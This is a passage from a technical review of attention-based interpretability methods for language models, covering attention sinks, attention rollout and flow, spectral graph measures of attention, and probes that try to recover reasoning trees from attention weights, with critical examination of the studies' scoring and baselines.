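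In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of 64 layers use full attention, and sinks appear in some of these layers but not others. Yang and Song counted a sink when at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, leaving out the earliest positions. On texts of 256 tokens, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. On texts of 64 tokens, 45 of the 50 had a sink in at least one layer. Averaging over layers would hide the differences between them, and a correction based on short texts could be wrong for long ones.

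The Chinese model Kimi K3 goes further. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and have no softmax matrix, and the other 24 are gated. Its developers advertise a context of a million tokens but report no sink measurements at that length.

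## Summarising attention across layers

After averaging heads and merging tokens, there is still a separate set of weights for every layer. To find which statements the model used overall, a researcher has to combine the layers or choose among them. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices reveals indirect paths that don't appear in any single row, such as the two-layer path from S1 through token 5. In a causal model, however, the product also assigns nearly all the weight to the first token.

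### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. Both also account for the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector and adds the layer's output to it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing the attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

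$$R^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I$$

The halves come from adding the two matrices and rescaling each row to sum to 1. Using them assumes that a layer's attention output matters exactly as much as the vector it updates.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices:

$$P=R^{(L)}R^{(L-1)}\cdots R^{(1)}$$

The entry in row i and column j of P is the share of position i's final vector that rollout credits to input token j. It is the sum over all paths from i back to j, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Suppose every layer of a model had the three-token matrix from the first section, whose last row is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Rollout would then credit the input tokens as follows at the last position:

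| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, attention only | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.449 |
| 2 layers, with half-weight identity | 0.126 | 0.176 | 0.697 |
| 32 layers, attention only | > 0.999 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 32 layers, with half-weight identity | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The last token gives token 1 the least attention in every layer, yet after 32 layers token 1 gets almost all the credit.

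Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds how much can flow from each input token to a given position. In the relay through token 5, both weights are 0.60, or 0.30 after mixing in the identity. Rollout gives that path a weight of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, while flow gives it a capacity of 0.30. Flow takes much more computation, which grows with the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the number of layers and the square of the number of tokens for rollout.

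To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the predicted probability of the correct answer, and compared these effects with the attention scores. They also compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. The rank correlations for the top layer were:

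| | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both methods clearly beat raw attention on the small model. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, none of the scores correlated much with the gradients. Both models were encoders, in which tokens attend in both directions, so the table contains no evidence about causal models.

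Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued for flow on the grounds that the flows of tokens in the same layer are Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players according to their contributions, and that raw attention and rollout scores cannot be. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, gave a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third that can pass on only 0.5 in total, so what one token adds depends on whether the other is included. They instead compute a separate flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows, which, as they acknowledge, makes the flows Shapley values by definition. In both versions the payoff is an amount of attention, so the Shapley values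 do not measure how much each token contributes to the model's answer.

### First-token domination

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards early tokens in a decoder, because the causal mask lets every position attend to the early tokens but only a few attend to the late ones. Hou and colleagues proved a strong form of this bias for a method like rollout, using one head per layer and leaving out the identity matrix.

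Let $s_i$ be the share of position i's content that the method credits to token 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its own share is always 1. Assume that every position gives token 1 a weight of at least ε in every layer. In the next layer, position i takes at least ε of its content from a position credited wholly to token 1. The rest comes from positions where the uncredited part, $1-s$, is no larger than it was anywhere in the layer below. The largest uncredited part therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε per layer, and after L layers

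$$s_i\ \ge\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

In a model with 32 layers, like LLaMA-7B, this gives token 1 a share of at least 0.275 for ε = 0.01 and 0.966 for ε = 0.1. Mixing in the half-weight identity halves ε, which lowers the bound for ε = 0.1 to 0.806. The true share can be much higher, because other tokens also pass on what they took from token 1. In the three-token example, ε is 0.09, so the bound with the identity is 0.77, but the actual share is 0.995. The share grows faster when there is a sink. If every position gives the start token a weight of 0.65, as in the six-token example, its share reaches 96% after three layers.

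The proof holds whether the first token is a start marker, a comma or a number in a list. It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Rollout therefore counts an idle head that gives 0.95 of its attention to a sink as replacing 95% of the position's content, or 47.5% when the identity matrix is averaged in. The proof shows that multiplying attention weights gives nearly the same answer for every prompt if the model is deep enough, which makes the product a poor input for a probe. Hou and colleagues describe this result as a problem with the model, in which the first token dominates all the token representations, but establishing that would require measuring the first token's influence on the model's vectors.

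### Corrections for position

Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising attention flow by the receptive field, the set of positions a token can attend to, but gave no formula. Metzger and colleagues proposed a test for such a formula. If every permitted attention weight has the same value c, each input token should have a corrected flow of c, whatever its position. In such a network with at least two layers, an input token can send c to the last position through its own position and each later one. In a 100-token prompt, the first token's uncorrected flow is therefore 100c and the last token's is c. Dividing each token's flow by the number of positions it can travel through would pass the test.

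Metzger and colleagues give the divisor as 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m for input token m, predicted position n and O tokens in total. The two m's cancel and leave 1 + O − n, which is the same for every input token and so can't change their order. The printed formula may be a misprint. Even the intended correction would account only for the number of routes, because it assumes equal weights, and sinks make weights very unequal.

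Deleting the first token from every matrix and rescaling the rows also fails, because token 2 can then attend only to itself and the proof applies to token 2 instead. In the three-token example, token 2 would get more than 0.999 of the credit after 32 layers.

A better correction is to replace the fixed half with a measurement. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, give each layer t its own weight for attention:

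$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\|X^{(t)}\|+\|\text{Attn}\|-\|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

$X^{(t-1)}$ holds the vectors before the attention step, Attn is the update that attention adds, and $X^{(t)}$ is their sum. If a layer adds an update of length 2 at right angles to vectors of length 10, the sum has length 10.2 and λ is about 0.11. Under the half-weight rule, the same layer would count as replacing half the content.

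They tested this on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured each position's influence on the next token using gradients averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, and confirmed the comparison by blanking out tokens. They then calculated how far credit would have to move, on average, to turn each rollout profile into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with the half-weight identity and 0.09 with measured weights. The measured influence was typically highest for early and recent tokens and lower in the middle. The first token therefore does not dominate these models the way the product of their attention matrices implies, and the half-weight identity hardly improves that product.

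The earlier paper *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that attention-only rollout collapses onto the first token as depth grows. Under similar assumptions, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that rollout with residual connections also collapses if the sum of the λ's grows without limit, but not if it stays finite. Any constant λ above zero therefore eventually leads to collapse. Real models have a fixed depth, so the size of the λ's matters more than what happens in the limit. In the bound above, λ multiplies ε, so with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 the minimum after 32 layers is 0.275, compared with 0.806 for the half-weight rule at the same ε.

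The profiles are averages over many texts, however, and for half the models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores, leaving only the effects of position. For the others, they included the value vectors and output projections in the matrices. Their results support using measured weights to predict how influence depends on position, but they don't show that the corrected rollout would identify the right statement in a ProofWriter puzzle.

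### Dropping layers instead of multiplying them

Hou and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their probe each layer's weights as separate inputs. This preserves the order of the layers, but it also includes layers that may have nothing to do with the task. For LLaMA-7B they therefore removed attention one layer at a time, starting from the top, and kept each removal if the total loss in performance stayed below 5%. This removed attention from 13 of the 32 layers for ProofWriter and 15 for the science questions. In a copy fine-tuned on ProofWriter, they removed it from 18 layers (the top 16, plus layers 9 and 13). Performance fell by about 2% in the end.

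For a 100-token prompt with eight statements, this cuts the 288 remaining numbers to 171 for ProofWriter and 153 for the science questions. The model also no longer needs to move information between positions in the removed layers. By layer 19, the last token's representation apparently contains the information needed for a ProofWriter answer, and the feed-forward networks in later layers can compute the answer from it. This fits the mental arithmetic results of Mamidanna and colleagues, where information moved between positions only in a few middle layers.

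Another advantage of removing attention only from the top is that the remaining matrices are the same as in the full model, because upper layers cannot affect lower ones. In the fine-tuned copy, removing attention from layers 9 and 13 changes the input to every later layer, so the matrices of the pruned model differ from those of the original.

The greedy search does not establish that 19 layers are the smallest sufficient set, because it can miss better combinations. A layer that is dispensable by itself may also share its function with one removed earlier. Hou and colleagues describe the selection data inconsistently, as a held-out development set in the main text and as test data in the appendix. Because the cuts are so coarse, the choice of data probably has little effect on the number of layers, but selecting on test data would make the 2% loss look slightly smaller than it is. The 5%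 allowance is also generous for the science questions, of which LLaMA-7B answered only about 56% correctly.

### Attention as a graph

Another way to summarise attention is to treat a layer's matrix as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links, and compute a few numbers that describe the graph's shape. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses such numbers, taken as a model reads a finished mathematical proof, to classify the proof as valid or invalid.

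The first step makes the links undirected by averaging each matrix with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

$$W=\tfrac12\left(A+A^{\top}\right)$$

After combining the heads, Noël computes the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each token's total link weight. The Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors describe how the graph is connected. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, is 0 if the graph is split into unconnected parts and increases as the parts become better connected.

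The eigenvectors make it possible to compare attention with the model's vectors. Those with small eigenvalues vary slowly across strong links, and those with large eigenvalues vary sharply. If $\hat x_m$ is the component of the token vectors along the m-th eigenvector, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) for N tokens is

$$\text{HFER}=\frac{\sum_{m>N/2}\|\hat x_m\|^2}{\sum_{m}\|\hat x_m\|^2}$$

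If two linked tokens have vectors that are single numbers, HFER is 0 when the numbers are equal, 0.2 when they are 3 and 1, and 1 when they are 1 and −1. A high HFER means that tokens that attend strongly to each other have very different vectors. HFER depends on the vectors as well as the attention weights, so it does not summarise attention alone. Noël also computes spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the energy is spread over the eigenvectors, and smoothness, a rescaled measure of how similar linked tokens are.

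### Valid and invalid proofs

Noël ran seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 454 proofs of competition problems in the proof-checking language Lean, 154 of them valid and 300 invalid. A threshold on a single measure at a single layer, tuned on all the proofs, classified 86% to 96% of them correctly. Accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9% under nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold on some proofs and tests them on others, and 73.6% to 83.5% on one held-out split. Always answering "invalid" would give about 57%.

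People wrote all the valid proofs and language models wrote all the invalid ones, so a measure could do well by detecting who wrote a proof without detecting anything about its logic. The first of Noël's two controls for this compared 16 model-written proofs that Lean had rejected for technical reasons with 16 that contained real errors. The Fiedler value in the last layer differed between the groups by 1.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but the other measures did not differ significantly. Noël found the group that supplied the 16 proofs rejected for technical reasons by looking at rejected proofs the spectral method had classified as valid, so the control partly selects for the difference it is meant to test.

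The second control is better. Noël made 40 corrupted versions of human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B's last layer, mean HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (1.10 standard deviations), and seven other comparisons also showed significant changes. The corrupted proofs keep their human style, so HFER responds to something besides authorship. But the invalid proofs in the main data had a mean of 0.450, so corrupting the logic reproduces only about 40% of the gap. The rest may come from authorship, length or more serious errors. Deleting a step or inserting a wrong lemma also makes the text less predictable, which could raise HFER even if the model doesn't follow the logic.

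Noël's proof search experiment also keeps authorship constant, because a model wrote all the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and HFER chose one. Its choice was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a random choice and 29.8% for the attempt the model considered most probable. This is useful evidence that HFER tracks quality among model-written proofs. However, simple probability separated valid from invalid proofs slightly better overall, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962 for HFER. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

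The labels are a further problem. For each model, Noël changed between 33 and 51 labels from invalid to valid on proofs that Lean had rejected but the spectral method had classified as valid. Some of these changes are justified, because Lean rejects sound proofs for reasons such as missing imports. But changing labels where the classifier disagrees with them, without also looking for errors where it agrees, raises its measured accuracy, and cross-validation cannot undo that. Two people audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and found that in seven of them (13.7%) the model had admitted that it could not finish.

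Some of the published numbers also conflict with the definitions. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, yet its reported averages include 1.012 and −0.144. Noël weights heads by their total attention, which is equal for every head, so the result should match a plain average, but the reported effects are 3.00 and 2.91. Noël also writes that valid proofs have higher entropy in every architecture, but in Llama-3.2-3B their entropy is lower at layer 25 and higher at layer 27. These discrepancies matter most for Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B, where smoothness was the best measure.

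The signal was much weaker for ordinary written reasoning. On 227 informal solutions to maths problems, the difference for Llama-3.2-1B fell to 0.78 standard deviations. The threshold correctly classified 77.1% of the full set, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the larger class. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, it correctly classified 68.4%.

### Length

Graph measures can change with text length even if every token attends in the same way. If each token gives half of its attention to itself and half to the token before it, the Fiedler value is 0.024 for 10 tokens and 0.00025 for 100. If the invalid proofs are typically longer or shorter than the valid ones, a threshold on this value could sort them by length.

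To check whether the method exploits proof length, Noël divided the proofs into five groups by length. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was between 91% and 98% in every group, and Noël concluded that the method does not exploit length. Judging that conclusion also requires the share of valid proofs in each group, because if 90% of the shortest proofs belonged to one class, always choosing that class would already give 90% accuracy in that group. Noël reported neither this share nor how well length alone classifies the proofs.

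Another breakdown suggests that complexity matters a great deal. Noël sorted the proofs by their number of tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between valid and invalid proofs was:

| Tactics in the proof | Proofs | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 |
| 2–3 | 69 | 3.29 |
| 4–6 | 72 | 2.09 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 |

The measure separates the classes best on proofs that need the least multi-step reasoning. A difference of 1.31 is still large, but a one-line proof and a long failed attempt differ in many ways other than validity, and the average over all 454 proofs poorly reflects how well the measure works on the harder ones.

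*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) tested spectral detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Controlling for length lowered the detectors' AUROC by as much as 0.28, though one of the paper's measures still scored between 0.62 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Hallucinated answers had unusually concentrated attention on one benchmark and unusually diffuse attention on another, so interpreting a high or low value requires labelled examples from the same kind of task.

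### Losing the direction of reading

Averaging an attention matrix with its transpose discards which token attended to which. In a causal model, token order would be enough to recover this, since only the later token of a pair can attend to the earlier one, but the eigenvalues contain no positions. For example, in one invented four-token pattern, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each give 0.30 of their attention to token 1 and the rest to themselves, so token 1 acts as a sink. In another, token 4 gives 0.30 to each of the first three tokens and 0.10 to itself, while those three attend only to themselves, so token 4 gathers content from all of them.

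| | Token 1 as sink | Token 4 gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues after symmetrising | 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.60 | 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.60 |
| Eigenvalues without symmetrising | 0, 0, 0, 0.90 | 0, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

Both patterns have a Fiedler value of 0.15, but they differ greatly for multi-step reasoning because only the second brings three pieces of information together at the position that predicts the answer. Dahlem and colleagues prove more generally that no measure based only on a matrix's singular values, or on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, can distinguish the matrix from its transpose. Measuring the matrix's asymmetry does not help, because its transpose is equally asymmetric. HFER can differ between the two patterns because it also uses the tokens' vectors, but it does not record the direction of attention either.

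Leaving the matrix unsymmetrised preserves the difference. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) proposed using the largest Laplacian eigenvalues from each head to detect hallucinations. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) then pointed out that a causal attention matrix and its Laplacian are both lower triangular, so the eigenvalues are just the Laplacian's diagonal entries. Each one equals the attention a token receives from all positions minus the attention it gives itself, which in the sink pattern is 0.90 for token 1 and 0 for the others. A researcher can get the same numbers by summing each column of the attention matrix without its diagonal entry, and a probe trained on them mostly detects sinks.

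Spectra other than the Laplacian's may contain more information. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) replaced the Laplacian eigenvalues with the 16 largest eigenvalues of a matrix based on differences between tokens. These often matched or exceeded the Laplacian features at detecting hallucinations, but the advantage was inconsistent, and richer Laplacian features could do as well.

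## Scoring a probe that recovers reasoning trees

Laplacian eigenvalues and similar measures can help classify a text, but they don't identify which statements a model used or in what order. Hou and colleagues tried to recover both with MechanisticProbe, which predicts the reasoning tree from the attention weights that remain after the reductions, one per statement in each layer.

### The algorithm

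If V is the set of statements in the tree G, and A is the reduced attention, the prediction splits into two parts:

$$P(G\mid A)=P(V\mid A)\cdot P(G\mid V,A)$$

The first factor concerns finding the useful statements, and the second concerns arranging them. Arranging them only requires each statement's height, because the trees in all three tasks have a single statement at every height above 0. The procedure is then:

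1. Run the language model on many prompts and reduce its attention to one weight per statement in each layer.
2. Train a nearest-neighbour classifier to label each statement as useful or useless.
3. Take the statements that really are useful and train a second nearest-neighbour classifier to predict their heights.
4. Repeat these steps with a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but no training.
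5. Score each classifier by how much it improves on its counterpart from the random model.

Suppose a model had only two layers, and the probe had stored one statement at height 0 with weights of 0.20 and 0.05 and another at height 1 with weights of 0.05 and 0.18. A new statement with weights of 0.17 and 0.06 would be closer to the first, so the probe would predict height 0. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and LLaMA-7B has 19 left on ProofWriter after pruning.

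The raw score of each classifier is its macro-F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are right) and recall (the share of the class that it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If F is the macro-F1 with the trained model and F_rand the macro-F1 with the random one, the final score is

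$$S=\frac{F-F_{\text{rand}}}{1-F_{\text{rand}}}$$

Hou and colleagues call this score S_P1 for finding the useful statements and S_P2 for predicting heights. On ProofWriter puzzles with 24 statements, the height classifier scored 90.51 out of 100 with LLaMA-7B and 51.77 with the random model. S_P2 is therefore (90.51 − 51.77)/(100 − 51.77), or 80.32 on the same scale, so the probe closed about 80% of the gap between the random model's score and a perfect score.

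*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same formula under the name "probe error reduction" and notes that it is negative when a probe does worse than its baseline. Hou and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but one of their results falls outside it. For GPT-2 before fine-tuning, at k = 7, the height classifier scored 51.11 against 51.75 for the random model, which gives −1.3, though the published entry is "< 1".

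Puzzles with only two statements have a bigger problem. Both statements are useful, so the probe only has to predict the height of each, and it scored 100 even with the random model. The formula then gives 0/0, but the published score is 100. An untrained network can't reason, so the probe must be getting the heights from the layout of these prompts, perhaps because the fact comes before the rule.

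### Results

On the number-sorting task with k = 2, fine-tuning raised S_P1 from 5.88 to 93.71 and S_P2 from 20.65 to 98.05. For k from 2 to 8, the fine-tuned models had S_P1 between 77 and 94 and S_P2 between 88 and 98. Training only the attention parameters, or only the feed-forward ones, gave similar scores.

S_P2 is less informative here than it looks because the number at height 1 is the answer. However a model found the answer, it would probably attend to it at the end to copy it. S_P1 is better evidence because it shows that the model also attends to smaller numbers it never outputs.

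Hou and colleagues then made the task harder by using lists of 64 numbers and k up to 32. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. S_P1 stayed above 30, but S_P2 dropped to 0 when k reached about 20. They conclude that the model performs two steps in sequence and that the second fails first. The results fit that conclusion, but S_P2 would also drop if the model stopped attending to the right answer because it could no longer determine it.

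The results for LLaMA-7B on ProofWriter puzzles of depth 1 are less tidy. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained four worked examples:

| Statements | Few-shot accuracy (%) | S_P1, few-shot | S_P2, few-shot | S_P1, fine-tuned | S_P2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
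| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

Few-shot accuracy fell by 9 points as the number of statements grew from 4 to 24, while S_P1 fell from 44.83 to 9.39. The fine-tuned model answered every puzzle correctly, yet its S_P1 was 17.33 with 24 statements. It almost certainly uses the relevant statements, so its low score mostly reflects what the reductions removed. Averaging over heads can hide the few heads that find the right rule, and the question's attention can miss information that reached the question through other tokens.

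Part of the drop comes from the scoring. With 4 statements, 2 of them useful, a classifier that labels 80% of each class correctly has a macro-F1 of 0.80, close to the 79.24 that Hou and colleagues report. With 24 statements, 2 of them useful, the same classifier would mislabel about four useless statements as useful. Its macro-F1 would fall to 0.64, and S_P1 would be about 30. The remaining drop, from 30 to 9, means that useful statements are also harder to tell apart from useless ones in the reduced attention when there are more distractors.

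S_P2 stays near 80 because the height classifier is given the correct set of useful statements, without distractors, instead of the set that the first classifier chose. A probe that had to find the useful statements itself could not rebuild most of the trees when the input has 24 statements. Its macro-F1 on that step is 53.25, and labelling every statement useless would give about 48.

For puzzles of depth 0, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82% to 100%, but S_P1 fell from 57.21 to 49.08. This contradicts Hou and colleagues' claim that the fine-tuned model always has higher probing scores than the few-shot one.

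The science questions show the opposite mismatch, so attending to the right statements is evidently not enough to answer correctly. For trees of depth 1, S_P1 was 97.49 and S_P2 was 61.73, but LLaMA-7B answered only 56% of the questions correctly. For trees of depth 2, the scores were 96.49 and 53.40, and accuracy was again about 55%.

Another possible reason is that the useless statements in the science questions are easier to recognise. ProofWriter repeats the same names and adjectives, so a puzzle may say that Erin is cold, kind, red and smart, and that Dave is cold and smart too. A head that matches words from the question will find them in many useless statements. If the useless statements in the science questions are about other subjects, matching words could be enough to find the useful statements. S_P1 would then partly measure how different the useless statements are, and a baseline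 that only counts shared words could test this.

### Layer by layer

To find out at which layer the information appears, Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the attention of only the first l layers, for each l. In fine-tuned GPT-2, S_P1 was already high in the first few layers and then rose slowly, while S_P2 did not become high until layer 10 of 12. In few-shot LLaMA-7B on ProofWriter, S_P1 stopped rising at layer 2, while S_P2 rose until the middle layers. The probe could identify statements at height 0 by layer 2, but those at height 1 only in the middle layers. The pattern was similar on science questions with trees of depth 1.

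Pan and colleagues summarise these results by saying that lower layers select statements and higher layers execute the reasoning steps. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for execution, because the probe detects a recognisable pattern in the attention to a statement but doesn't test whether the model derives anything from that statement.

The selection result for LLaMA-7B is also weaker than it sounds. Each score includes all the layers below, so a flat curve after layer 2 means later layers add nothing the probe can use. With 20 statements, the curve flattens at around 11 out of 100, so the attention of the first two layers reveals only a little about which statements are useful. Simple word matching would probably show up in those layers.

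### Short trees and ambiguous ones

Two thirds of the ProofWriter test puzzles with trees of depth 0 or 1 have depth 0, which means one of the statements gives the answer directly. The rest require applying one rule. These puzzles can show that a model selects a statement or combines a rule with a fact, but not that it uses the result of one step in the next.

In trees of depth 1, height also nearly coincides with sentence type, since facts are typically at height 0 and the rule is at height 1. A trained model may well attend differently to rules and facts whether or not they matter for the question, and that alone could produce a high S_P2. Hou and colleagues could check this by applying their height classifier to the useless statements. If it also put useless rules at height 1, it would be recognising rules rather than reasoning steps.

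Hou and colleagues left out deeper trees because they can be ambiguous. In the puzzle that asks whether Erin is white, merging the two rules first, instead of applying them to her one at a time, changes the height of every statement:

| Statement | Dataset's tree | Rules merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is cold | 0 | 2 |
| If someone is cold then they are rough | 1 | 0 |
| If someone is rough then they are white | 2 | 1 |

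A supervised probe can learn any consistent relationship between attention patterns and labels, so it can score perfectly even if the model never follows the dataset's tree. Suppose the model attends to statements in the order it uses them, from early layers to late ones. If it always follows the dataset's tree, the probe can learn that early attention means height 0. If it always merges the rules first, "Erin is cold" always gets late attention, and the probe learns that late attention means height 0. The probe scores perfectly in both cases, so only the layer-by-layer results can show the order in which the model uses the statements.

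A model that uses each route half the time would get a poor score. Early attention would correspond to height 0 in half the puzzles and height 1 in the other half, and the middle and late layers would be just as ambiguous. The best possible macro-F1 would be about 0.50. With a baseline of one third, S_P2 would be 25, even though the model solved every puzzle by a valid sequence of steps.

Some ambiguity remains even when the trees are limited to depth 1. To decide whether Erin is rough, a model can start from the fact that she is cold and look for a rule that applies. It can also start from the question, find the rule that ends in "rough" and then check whether Erin is cold. The circuit in *A Implies B* locates the rule before the fact, and Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-search model also worked backwards from the goal. The layer-by-layer results suggest that LLaMA-7B attends to the fact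 first, but the dataset has labels only for this order.

Models can also reach correct answers without going through the steps. Pan and colleagues review several studies of such shortcuts. In one, models treated arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter, which worked on fixed templates but failed when the premises came in random order. A probe that finds the right statements in attention could still give such a model a high score, because the model has to read the right numbers either way.

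### What the random model rules out

Hou and colleagues call their random-model baseline a control task, citing *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), but that paper uses the term for a task that keeps the trained model and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For predicting parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so its accuracy on them indicates how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

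In a test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task (97.2% and 97.3%), but on the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

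The two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, and one on an untrained network was 96.3% accurate. Hou and colleagues' formula would give these accuracies a score of only 8, which would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

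Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving every word one fixed random tag creates a task unlike natural language, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on such a control, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests had indicated that this probe learns little by itself. The paper attributes the high score to the model's own vectors, which make the random tags easy to learn. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, treats random features and control tasks as separate checks.

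For the tree probe, memorisation is probably the smaller risk, because the classifier receives about 20 attention weights per statement and not vectors that identify its words. The random model is useful for a different reason. It shows how much a probe can get from the format of the prompts and the architecture, and the two-statement puzzles show that this can be everything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives another example. Probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none could be distinguished statistically from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. The paper recommends comparing with many random copies and computing

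$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of random copies}}$$

If none of 100 copies matches the trained model, this gives 1/101, or about 0.01. Hou and colleagues report a single baseline value for each condition, but they write that rerunning their experiments with other random seeds gave roughly the same results.

Comparing with a random model can't rule out that the probe detects attention habits learned in training but unrelated to solving the puzzle, such as attending to repeated words. Testing that requires a trained model that can't do the task, such as GPT-2 before it is fine-tuned to sort numbers. Its accuracy was zero, but S_P1 still reached 25.87 at k = 7, so a score in that range doesn't show that a model can solve the task. Hou and colleagues report no such comparison for ProofWriter. They could have used LLaMA-7B without worked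 examples, which got only about 50% of the puzzles right, no better than guessing. If its attention gave similar probing scores, the scores in the table would be weak evidence of reasoning.

The same issue arises for models that reason in vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers found patterns in one such model, Coconut, that looked like a search through several paths at once. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) repeated the analysis on matched control models that lacked the supposed mechanism. The controls reproduced or reversed the patterns, so the patterns alone could not be evidence for the mechanism.

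### Looking for the tree in hidden states

More recent probes look for the same kind of structure in hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token. Hidden states contain the information computed at a position, whereas attention weights only show which positions that information was drawn from. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial school maths problems whose quantities depend on one another. Their probes indicated that the hidden states encoded which quantities the solution would need before the model wrote its first step. The probes also recovered, with good accuracy, which quantities depended on which before the question appeared in the input. These included dependencies that the solution never needed, so a probe can recover a correct dependency graph that is partly irrelevant to the answer.

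*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses ProofWriter but includes deeper proofs. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a network of one-way links without loops, so it can represent a conclusion that several later steps reuse. In these graphs, the nodes are facts and conclusions and the links are rules, which avoids the overlap between height and sentence type in Hou and colleagues' trees. For each node, Zhong, He and colleagues gave the model the full set of facts and rules followed by that node's sentence, and averaged the vectors over the sentence's tokens. Linear probes then predicted the node's depth, its distance from other nodes and whether two nodes were linked.

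The paper defines a statement's depth as the length of its longest path to the final conclusion. In one puzzle, Fiona is nice if she is both green and red. "Fiona is green" leads directly to "Fiona is nice", but it is also used to prove that she is red. That longer path goes from green to young to smart to red to nice, so "Fiona is green" is four steps from the conclusion.

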